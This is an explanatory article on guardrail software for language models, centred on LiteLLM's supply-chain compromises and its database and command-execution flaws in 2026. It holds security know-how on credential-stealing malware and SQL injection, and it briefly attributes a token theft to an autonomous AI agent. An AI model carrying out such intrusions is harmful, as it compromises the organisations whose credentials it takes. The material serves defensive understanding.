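# Vulnerabilities in LLM guardrails: flaws, bypasses and maintenance of the software meant to keep language models safe

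## What guardrail software is and where it runs

Guardrail software sits outside a large language model (LLM) and checks, changes or blocks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Companies put it around chat assistants, coding agents and other applications that send requests to models from providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It removes personal data from prompts, looks for attempts to hijack the model, filters harmful answers and sometimes decides which model gets a request. Providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A company that rents a model has little say over that training, but it does control its guardrail software.

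A guardrail is also an ordinary program. It has bugs, it relies on other people's code, and its owners may stop maintaining it. It must read some of the most sensitive text in the application, and it often runs next to passwords and keys. Each guardrail therefore adds to the application's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can send data to a system or run code in it. Whether a guardrail removes more risk than it adds depends on how much it catches and what an attacker gains by breaking it.

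Five open-source projects show the range. LiteLLM gives applications one interface to more than a hundred models. It comes as a Python library and as a gateway, a server that routes requests between applications and model providers and usually holds the providers' keys. Guardrails AI is a Python package that runs checks, mostly on a model's output. NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, is a toolkit for adding programmable rules to conversational applications, such as a rule against discussing politics. Presidio, from Microsoft, finds and masks personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and card numbers. LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, scans for harmful language, data leaks and prompt injection, according to its entry on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python packages.

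### One request, there and back

For example, when a customer asks an insurance company's chat assistant about a refund and gives a name and card number, the message first reaches the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, the gateway extracts the text, any images, the definitions of tools the model may use and the caller's identity, and passes them to whichever checks the company has set up. The gateway can change any of these, as well as the choice of model.

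The gateway also has access to the most secrets. Its master key can create other keys, as LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains, and its database contains the company's keys to every model provider. LiteLLM encrypts those provider keys but, according to its encryption FAQ, keeps logged requests and cached prompts in plain text. The encryption helps if someone steals a copy of the database, but much less if someone takes over the running gateway. LangWatch, which makes another gateway, points out that the gateway needs the decrypted key to call the provider.

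LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* (PHI is protected health information) describes a set-up in which the PII detector, Presidio, runs in two containers separate from the gateway. One finds personal data and attaches a confidence score to each finding; the other replaces the data with a placeholder. The company can mask some kinds of data and refuse any message that contains others. It can also have the gateway put the original values back into the reply, so that the customer sees them but the provider does not. The detector reads customers' personal data unmasked, but it needs no provider key. One setting masks only the company's logs and sends the original text to the provider, so a company that uses a PII detector may still be sending personal data outside.

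The message then goes to a prompt-injection classifier, a model trained to label text as an attack or as harmless. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It can come from the user, or from a web page or document that the model reads. Many classifiers return a score, which the gateway compares with a threshold. Cygnal, a service from the security company Gray Swan that checks for prompt injection among other things, returns a score from 0 to 1. The configuration in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* flags any score of 0.5 or above. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless messages. Cygnal runs on Gray Swan's servers, so the text it checks leaves the company that uses it. When Cygnal checks a model's answer, it normally also receives the preceding conversation, including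 tool results.

Timing limits what these checks can do. A check that finishes before the model call can mask text or block the request. LiteLLM can also run a check alongside the call to save time, but then an edit may come too late to change the request. The check can still keep the answer from the user, but the provider already has the message, and with Cygnal the company also pays for the discarded answer.

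The language model receives what remains, along with the developer's instructions and any documents the application has retrieved. The model normally has no credentials, but in many applications it can generate tool calls, such as a search of the refund database, which the application runs with its own credentials. A hijacked model can therefore access whatever its tools can access. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools) check the inputs to a tool and can also check the result before it reaches the model.

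Last, an output validator checks the answer and passes, edits or rejects it. In the example in LiteLLM's *Guardrails.ai*, Guardrails AI does this from a separate server. Validation is harder when an assistant displays its answer word by word. If a company writes its own after-the-call check for LiteLLM, by default the check runs once the user has received the whole answer, so it can record a bad answer but cannot stop it. A different hook checks the text as it arrives. LiteLLM's built-in checks, such as the one for Amazon's Bedrock service, hold back the whole answer until it passes, so the user has to wait.

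NeMo Guardrails covers much of the same route in one product. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists five kinds of "rail" in order: input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents, dialog rails that steer the conversation, execution rails for tools, and output rails for the answer.

### Failing open and failing closed

Any of these checks can crash, time out or return nonsense. When that happens, a guardrail that fails open lets the request continue unchecked, while one that fails closed stops it.

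Guardrail products differ in whether they fail open or closed by default, even on the same gateway. LiteLLM's Cygnal integration fails open. If the service returns an error, gives no usable score or takes longer than 30 seconds, the request proceeds and the gateway logs the failure. LiteLLM's integration for *Vigil Guard*, a detection product that companies run on their own servers, fails closed. Operators can reverse either setting. Cisco wrote *Fail modes* because its DefenseClaw product has three separate settings that use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed", covering different layers of the system.

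An attacker who can make a guardrail time out can disable it without users noticing if it fails open, or make the assistant unavailable if it fails closed. Failing closed seems better where a missed attack could move money or leak records. Failing open is easier to justify where the check only produces statistics.

### Library, service or gateway

What an attacker gains from a flaw depends heavily on where the guardrail runs. A guardrail library runs inside the application that calls it, so any code an attacker runs through the library has the application's privileges. That code can read the same files as the application, along with the database passwords and keys the application has loaded. LLM Guard is usually a library, and so is NeMo Guardrails in its simplest form.

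Running a guardrail as a separate service, such as Presidio in its containers, limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who breaks into the service can read or alter the text that passes through it, which may be serious for a PII detector, but does not automatically get the application's credentials. But the service listens on a network, so anyone who can reach it can send it data.

A gateway may serve every application in a company, so a single flaw can expose all their prompts and every provider key. It also runs checks written by other people. A custom guardrail for LiteLLM is a Python class that the gateway loads and runs in its own process, where mistakes can leak secrets with no attacker involved. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that when a custom guardrail returned the full request data, the gateway could log that data along with headers containing callers' API keys in plain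 text. Administrators with access to the spending logs could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the connected monitoring system. LiteLLM rated the bug as high severity and said its duration was unknown.

LiteLLM and NeMo Guardrails can both run as a library or as a server, so the product's name alone is not enough to tell which arrangement a company has. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a third, in which NeMo Guardrails runs as a service and a gateway enforces its rules on tool calls.

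### The supply chain, and packages nobody chose

A guardrail reaches a company's machines through a supply chain. Maintainers, the people or organisations that fix and release a project, write source code. A build system turns that code into a package and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI, where users get it. The package they install can differ from the public source code, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the company mozilla.ai, treats that mismatch as a risk in its own right. Attackers can also target the build system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version in October 2026 after an attacker stole staff credentials.

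Guardrails add two further dependencies, model weights and plug-ins. Classifiers need weights, the large files of numbers that training produces, and some formats for those files can carry code that runs when a program loads them. Protect AI publishes modelscan, a scanner that looks for such code. LiteLLM's documentation lists about fifty guardrails that plug into its gateway, many of them from outside companies. Settings can also include code, as in NeMo Guardrails, where a configuration folder may contain Python files as well as lists of options.

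Most packages have dependencies, other packages they need in order to work. Suppose a small team installs one package, Guardrails AI, to catch gibberish in its chatbot's answers. According to depscope's *guardrails-ai* page, part of an independent index of packages, version 0.10.0 has 55 dependencies, including LiteLLM. For the team, LiteLLM is a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency, and the installer fetches it automatically. Even if the team calls its model provider directly and has never heard of LiteLLM, LiteLLM's code is now on the machine that holds the team's keys.

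Unused code can still do harm. According to a Microsoft analysis reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the malware in the October release of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Whether a team like the one above would have received that release depends on the day it ran the installer and which LiteLLM versions Guardrails AI accepts.

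"Pinning" a dependency, or allowing only one version of it, reduces that exposure. Protect AI's *pyproject.toml*, the file that lists what LLM Guard needs, named twelve packages in a copy from about mid-2024, including both main parts of Presidio and two large machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Transformers. The file allowed exactly one version of Transformers. A pin like that keeps out a malicious new release, but it also blocks every later security fix until someone at LLM Guard changes the line.

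### Four kinds of failure

Failures of guardrail software fall into four kinds, and the remedy is different for each.

The familiar kind of flaw is a programming mistake in the component's code that lets an attacker read data or run commands. The maintainer fixes it, and users install the update.

A malicious release is a harmful version of a genuine package that an attacker publishes under the package's real name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from March 2026, in which LiteLLM releases carried malware that harvested credentials. Installing such an update causes the damage, and the user then has to remove the package and replace every key and password that the machine could reach.

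A missed detection occurs when the software runs as its developers built it but lets through an input it should have stopped. Security researchers call such an input a bypass. No update fixes this problem completely. On its *Presidio* page, Microsoft warns that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and advises users to add other protections. Retraining or new rules can lower the rate of misses, but someone has to test the software to learn what that rate is.

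The end of maintenance is the least noticeable of the four, because nothing breaks on the day a maintainer stops work. After that, newly found flaws go unfixed, pinned dependencies become outdated, and classifiers face attacks developed after they were trained. Users have to switch to another product or maintain the software themselves.

### CVEs, advisories and severity scores

A CVE, such as CVE-2026-48710, is a shared identifier for a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An advisory is a public notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Advisories have their own identifiers, so one flaw can have several names. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, lists CVE-2026-48710 as GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w. Under certain conditions, that flaw could let outsiders bypass the login on LiteLLM's management functions, and version 1.84.0 fixed it.

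Many advisories carry a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical". The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that could do to an affected installation. It does not measure how many installations are affected or whether anyone has attacked them. CVE-2026-35030, another way past LiteLLM's login, was rated critical but affected only gateways with an optional login method switched on. Two flaws with the lower rating of "high", which LiteLLM fixed by the same version, did not depend on that option but required the attacker to have a valid key to the gateway. For a company with the default settings and many key holders, the "high" flaws were more urgent.

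Advisories also record malicious releases. Schaumann (2026) alerted a security mailing list to the March attack in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, which cited two such advisories, PYSEC-2026-2 and GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76. Missed detections and abandoned projects rarely get an entry of either kind, so a company that relies on a scanner to check its installed packages against published advisories will usually get no warning when its classifier begins to miss attacks or is no longer maintained.

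## The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both versions copied passwords and keys from the machines that ran them and sent the copies to a server the attackers controlled. The attackers had stolen the company's package-publishing credentials through a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. They did not exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's code.

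### The attack on Trivy

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically whenever they build their software. A scanner needs broad read access, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that this includes the environment variables and configuration files where build systems often keep passwords. Anyone who controls the scanner can therefore read those passwords.

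In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a token with broad permissions. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and began to replace its credentials and cancel the old ones. But it did not replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

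At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. Four minutes later it published a malicious version of Trivy itself. Developers who had used the same version of the add-on safely for months could now receive the attackers' code under the same label. According to an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Trend Micro, the genuine scan still ran after the malicious code and printed its usual output, so developers had no visible reason for suspicion.

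TeamPCP used the credentials it collected to attack more projects. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm (the JavaScript package registry), then to Checkmarx KICS (another security scanner), LiteLLM and, on 27 March, the Python package telnyx. SOCRadar also attributes later attacks to the group, including one on software from the AI company Mistral. According to Trend Micro, TeamPCP did not specifically target AI software. LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran Trivy.

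### From the scanner to PyPI

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why a malicious version of the scanner Trivy could reach LiteLLM's publishing credentials. All the build steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. That environment held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries as permanent secrets. The build also did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up the malicious one automatically.

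It is less clear how the attackers then used the credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers appear to have bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly, perhaps through a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI attributes the releases to an exposed API token. SOCRadar mentions another account, in which LiteLLM's own build published the packages. A direct upload fits the evidence better. FutureSearch, whose researcher found the malware, notes that neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in the repository's main branch.

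Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. According to Trend Micro, its malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its code ran whenever Python started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. The change gave the attackers many more potential victims, but it also led to the discovery of the attack.

### Discovery and quarantine

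Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a plug-in for the coding tool Cursor. The plug-in installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and McMahon's computer soon ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which set off the malware again, and so on until the machine froze. This was a bug in the malware, and Trend Micro thinks that without it the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

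McMahon's findings spread quickly, but the public GitHub report, where users would naturally look for a warning, soon became useless. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded at 13:03 UTC that the project owner's account had closed the report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were burying the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's accounts.

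PyPI received 13 reports through its malware-reporting button. The first came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. A quarantine stops people from installing any version of a project while administrators investigate, so for several hours nobody could install the clean versions of LiteLLM from PyPI either. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the two malicious versions by 16:00 UTC, and FutureSearch reported at 20:15 that PyPI had lifted the quarantine.

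*Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* states that Sonatype's detection system blocked both versions within seconds. Sonatype sells that system, which protects only its users. PyPI can also quarantine a package automatically when trusted researchers report it. This worked for telnyx three days later, but the package still stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes because somebody first had to notice the malware and report it.

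### What the releases collected

The malware looked for almost any kind of credential that a server or developer's computer might hold. The official advisory, which Schaumann reproduced in full, lists private keys used to log in to other machines, credentials for code repositories, database settings, command histories and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories, including API keys for language models. The malware also tried to obtain cloud credentials from the machine's hosting provider and use them to fetch more secrets.

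Besides stealing credentials, the malware installed a program that checked every 50 minutes for new software to run. In Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, the malware tried to spread from one machine to the rest. Removing the package and replacing the credentials was therefore not always enough, and Sonatype advised that rebuilding the machine was in many cases the safest course.

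A gateway's host is an especially valuable target for such malware because the gateway needs the model providers' keys, a database password and often credentials for logging systems and cloud services. Operators commonly supply these as environment variables, which any code in the same process can read.

Malware can do more damage on build machines because, as SOCRadar notes, they often hold credentials for source code, cloud accounts, package registries and production systems. If the malware finds a publishing credential there, the attacker can use it to infect another genuine package and steal credentials from that package's users. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it produces new credentials. The attackers had moved from Trivy to LiteLLM this way in five days.

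### How long the packages were available

Published estimates of the exposure run from 40 minutes to more than five hours.

| Source | What it gives as the end | Time from 10:39 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | PyPI's quarantine | about 40 minutes |
| SOCRadar | quarantine at about 11:19 | about 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | quarantine at 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| Sonatype | no exact time | at least 2 hours |
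| PyPI | quarantine, at about 13:11 by its figures | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Trend Micro | quarantine | about 3 hours |
| LiteLLM's warning to users | 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the best one because PyPI runs the registry and has the records of the upload, the reports and the quarantine. PyPI puts the first report at about 11:58 UTC, more than half an hour after the time FutureSearch and SOCRadar give for the quarantine.

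The download figures also fit the longer period better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and it puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute. Over 152 minutes, the malicious versions would have averaged about 780 downloads a minute, a little under half the normal rate, which is plausible because many users had pinned their installs to an older version. Over 46 minutes, the average would have been about 2,600 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions.

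The packages were therefore available for about two and a half hours. If PyPI counted from the second upload, it quarantined them at about 13:24 rather than 13:11. The 16:00 limit in LiteLLM's warning matches the time by which the company and PyPI had deleted the packages. Because the accounts differ so much, this cautious limit is sensible for anyone checking old logs.

LiteLLM's notice includes two user-contributed scripts that search a company's build logs for the malicious versions. By default, they check only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's timeline, the packages remained available for almost half an hour after that, so a company that kept the default hours could get a clean result despite having installed the malware.

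### Why the official Docker image was unaffected

Many companies run the LiteLLM gateway from an official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs. LiteLLM reported that the image was safe because its build pins dependencies to fixed versions and "does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages". An image also doesn't change after it is downloaded, so a company that had downloaded one the week before was still running the same software on 24 March.

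Companies that built their own images had no such protection if their instructions asked for the latest LiteLLM, and people who received LiteLLM through another package didn't have it either. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Several well-known projects, including MLflow and CrewAI, changed their requirements the same day. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching the newest version.

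But pinning was only part of the reason the Docker image stayed clean. The image's users were also lucky that the attackers chose PyPI. The build environment that exposed LiteLLM's PyPI credentials also held its credentials for publishing Docker images, so the attackers could probably have published a malicious image, and pinned dependencies would not have stopped them. TeamPCP had already put malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public registry, on 22 March.

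Pinning also fails if an attacker can change what a version label refers to, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels. PyPI therefore recommends lock files, which record a cryptographic hash of each package as well as its version number. The hash is computed from the file's contents, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. For tools from GitHub, PyPI recommends naming an exact commit rather than a label, because nobody can change what a commit refers to.

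PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both LiteLLM versions with plenty of time to spare. But it also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that lets those fixes through.

### Downloads, exposed organisations and victims

PyPI's total of 119,000 downloads and FutureSearch's count of 46,996 for the first 46 minutes are both poor estimates of the number of victims. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times in a day, and some copies of 1.82.7 may never have run their malicious code, which ran only when the gateway component loaded. But a single download into a shared image can put the malware on many machines.

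The security company CloudSEK made a much larger claim in August 2026. It had obtained about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured, and it linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stressed that these totals were not a victim count. SecurityWeek described the 434,000 items as build pipelines rather than files, but it also quoted CloudSEK's warning that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure".

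Most of that exposure did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records from the dataset, one for each organisation, and found that 2,085, or 95%, showed signs of collection before 24 March. The earliest dated from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy appeared. The other 103 organisations showed no sign of earlier collection, but they cannot all be attributed to LiteLLM, because the attackers were using other compromised tools in the same days. LiteLLM may also have exposed more than 103 organisations, since the dataset is only a sample and some organisations may have lost credentials through both Trivy and LiteLLM. SOCRadar's headline nevertheless links all 2,500 companies to a LiteLLM breach.

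The dataset shows what kinds of credentials the campaign as a whole collected. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321. It rated 56% of the matches between records and organisations as high confidence. That rating reflects confidence about whose machine a file came from, not whether anyone used the credentials in it.

Attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy in at least one case. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy compromise had led to a break-in at one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, where the attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Soon after the LiteLLM attack, Trend Micro wrote that there was no public confirmation that anyone had used the credentials stolen through LiteLLM before the takedown. Such evidence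 can take months to surface, and SOCRadar later saw a broker on Telegram offering data from both attacks for sale.

A full forensic report might settle some of this. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to examine its build and publishing systems, and LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* reports that Mandiant and a second firm, Veria Labs, have completed a forensic review. But no LiteLLM blog post up to 23 November 2026 has a title announcing a final report on the March attack. The company's explanation of how the attackers got in still comes from its posts in the first week, which described the findings as its present understanding.

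### What LiteLLM changed, and what each change would have prevented

LiteLLM first acted to prevent another attack. It paused releases for about a week, which kept anyone who still had access from hiding malware in a routine update. It also rotated its PyPI, GitHub and Docker credentials and replaced its maintainer accounts. These measures could not have prevented the March releases, but thorough credential rotation by Aqua at the start of the month might have, because TeamPCP entered Trivy with credentials that still worked after Aqua's clean-up.

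The company also compared the published packages from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code they were supposed to contain and found no sign of tampering, so users knew which version they could go back to. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0, the first from a rebuilt pipeline.

Three changes in that pipeline correspond to the three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff had identified:

- Separate environments for testing, security scans and publishing. A malicious scanner could still have run, but it would not have found the publishing credentials.
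- Short-lived publishing credentials, through what PyPI calls trusted publishing. A stolen credential would have expired quickly, so the attackers would have had to use it almost at once.
- Pinned build tools, with a waiting period before upgrades. A build that named an exact, older copy of Trivy would not have installed the malicious one.

Any one of these would probably have stopped the March attack, or at least made it much harder. When LiteLLM described the work on 27 March, it had pinned the tools it used on GitHub but was still working on those it used on CircleCI, where the theft had taken place.

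LiteLLM also began to sign its Docker images cryptographically, so that users can check that an image comes from the company. Signing would have made no difference in March, because the attackers published Python packages and did not change the Docker images. It would have helped if they had used the stolen Docker credentials to upload an image, because they could not have signed it without the signing key.

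### The October compromise as a test

The new pipeline failed to stop an attack within its first seven months. LiteLLM said that on 21 October 2026 its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware, so users of those images, who had been safe in March, were at risk.

Jensen and Wang trace the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed the error quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The owner's permissions allowed the attacker to switch off the protections on the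 release process.

The March measures had some effect. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way, but the approval rules prevented it. The attacker then overrode those rules with the owner's token, which carried more risk of discovery. The last step, publishing a release, normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

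Separate environments and short-lived publishing credentials protect against a compromised tool inside the pipeline, but much less against someone who can rewrite the pipeline. The signatures did not help either, because the company's own system signed the malicious images, so they would have passed a user's signature check.

LiteLLM responded somewhat faster than in March. PyPI stopped distributing the malicious version after about 1 hour and 45 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer while the company woke the people who had access to the registry. Martin reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. This time there is direct evidence that someone used what the malware stole. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

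## The LiteLLM database flaw exploited in April 2026

Less than a month after the malicious releases of March, LiteLLM fixed a serious flaw in its own code. CVE-2026-42208 let anyone who could reach the gateway over a network read its database without a valid key. LiteLLM learned of it through its bug bounty programme. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 have the flaw, and 1.83.7 fixes it. The affected range includes 1.82.6, the last version before the March attack, and 1.83.0, the first from the rebuilt pipeline, so users who had moved to either version to avoid the malware were still vulnerable.

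### How the flaw worked

Many applications send instructions to their databases in a language called SQL, and these instructions often include text a user has typed, such as a name in a search box. It is safest to send the instruction and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. If the application instead pastes the text into the instruction, the database cannot separate the developer's words from the user's. An attacker can then type something that the database carries out as a further instruction, which is called SQL injection. Prompt injection takes its name from this older problem, but SQL injection is much easier to fix because databases can keep instructions and data apart.

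According to the official CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the gateway checked a caller's key by putting it into the text of a database query. An attacker could therefore send SQL in place of a key. Version 1.83.7 passes the key as a separate value.

Attackers could exploit the flaw without logging in because it was in the login check. The gateway has to read a key to check it, so this code must accept input from anyone. Most of the gateway's other functions run after the check, so only someone with a valid key can exploit a flaw in them.

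LiteLLM describes the danger more cautiously than the CVE record does. It says an attacker could reach the faulty query "under certain conditions", and that the harm would depend on the gateway's settings, its network exposure, the database's permissions and the data stored there. One condition for reaching the query involved error handling, and *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that operators who could not update at once could block the attack by turning off error logs.

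### What the database holds

A gateway's database holds credentials for other systems, so an SQL injection flaw there can expose more than the customer and order records that such a flaw typically exposes in an online shop. In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis from the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) identifies three valuable kinds of record: the virtual keys that the gateway issues to its users, the credentials for model providers, and the gateway's stored settings, which typically include its master key and the database login details.

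Someone with a stolen virtual key could use the company's models at its expense from anywhere, because LiteLLM does not tie keys to network addresses by default. A provider credential can be worth more. Clark gives the example of an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, stored beside credentials for Anthropic and Amazon. The database may also contain logged prompts from every application that uses the gateway. MITRE says an attacker may have been able to change the data as well as read it.

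Clark concludes that an SQL injection against a LiteLLM database is in practice an attack on every provider account behind it. That is probably too strong, because Clark does not account for LiteLLM's encryption of the provider keys. But a company could still suffer a serious leak through the plain-text prompts.

### From the fix to the federal deadline

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fix in version 1.83.7 |
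| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its GitHub page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 8 May | The CVE record appears, and the US government lists the flaw as exploited |
| 11 May | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

The release date comes from Paganini and the next three times from Clark. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) also dates its entry to 24 April.

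Clark's figure of 36 hours between disclosure and attack starts when GitHub added the advisory to its global database. Automatic tools that warn developers get their information from that database, so the figure is a fair measure of how long many defenders had to react. It is a weaker measure of the attacker's speed, because by the time of the first observed attempt, the advisory had been on LiteLLM's own page for more than five days and the corrected code had been available for about a week. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers often start work on a flaw in open-source AI software as soon as the fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE. Other attackers may have tried this one earlier without Sysdig seeing them.

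Attacks can begin much sooner. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes decoy systems that the security company Zenity set up to look like real corporate AI. The decoys recorded hundreds of attempts against LiteLLM on the day it patched a flaw that let attackers run code. A three-day cooldown on new releases, of the kind PyPI suggested after March, would have allowed companies to install version 1.83.7 on 22 April, four days before the first attempt that Sysdig saw. The same cooldown would have left a company exposed to the attacks that Zenity recorded, unless it made an exception for security fixes.

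The last two dates in the table concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Civilian federal agencies must deal with each flaw by a set date, and many private companies use the list to decide what to fix first. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that CISA gave agencies from a Friday to the following Monday to apply the supplier's measures or stop using the product.

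The deadline was short, but it started only when CISA listed the flaw, 12 days after the first observed attempt to exploit it. The full CVE record was published the same day, so a company that relied on either source for warnings would have received none until then.

### Why the flaw has two severity scores

MITRE's record gives the flaw a score of 9.3, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208* gives it 9.8. The scores differ because MITRE's record uses version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Red Hat's uses version 3.1, which has a different formula. Both rate the flaw as easy to exploit over a network without a login, with serious consequences for the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the gateway's data.

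The difference between the two scores hardly matters here, since both count as "critical", but it can be much larger for other flaws. *CVE-2025-66405* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a flaw in another gateway, Portkey, at 6.9 ("medium") under version 4.0 and 9.8 ("critical") under version 3. A company that fixes flaws in order of score could put the same flaw near the top of its list or well down it, depending on which version its scanner uses.

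The 9.3 score also leaves out much of what makes a gateway's database valuable. CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the faulty program separately from harm to other systems, and the assessment of CVE-2026-42208 records no harm to other systems, even though stolen provider credentials would work on other companies' services.

### Attempts without a confirmed theft

The attacker whom Sysdig observed on 26 April seemed to know LiteLLM's database well, directly requesting the three kinds of valuable record and skipping less useful ones. This did not require inside knowledge, because LiteLLM's source code is public. The requests came from two network addresses over about 40 minutes, and Clark thinks one operator was behind both.

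Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used a stolen key or created a new one. Clark describes the finding as "not a confirmed compromise" and suggests that the attacker either failed to get a working key or chose not to use it. *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, also reports no confirmed use of stolen keys by 30 April. CISA's listing records that attackers were exploiting the flaw but does not name a victim or give any losses. The copy kept by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) marks the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown".

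An attacker can copy a database and wait months before using its contents, so operators had to decide whether to assume theirs had been copied. Clark advises them to treat any gateway that was exposed to the internet while it had the flaw as compromised, and to replace every key it held. LiteLLM asks operators only to update and, if outsiders could reach the gateway, to search the database's query history for signs of an attack. The search is quicker than replacing every key, but it is possible only if the database kept that history.

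### The flaw that let attackers run commands

The clearest case of theft from a LiteLLM database involved a different flaw, CVE-2026-42271. The maintainers published their advisory, which GCVE reproduces as *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), on 25 April. LiteLLM lets users test a connection to an external tool before saving it. In versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, anyone with a valid key, even the most limited one, could use this test to run commands on the gateway's machine with the gateway's privileges. Version 1.83.7, which fixed the database flaw, also fixed this one by restricting the test to administrators.

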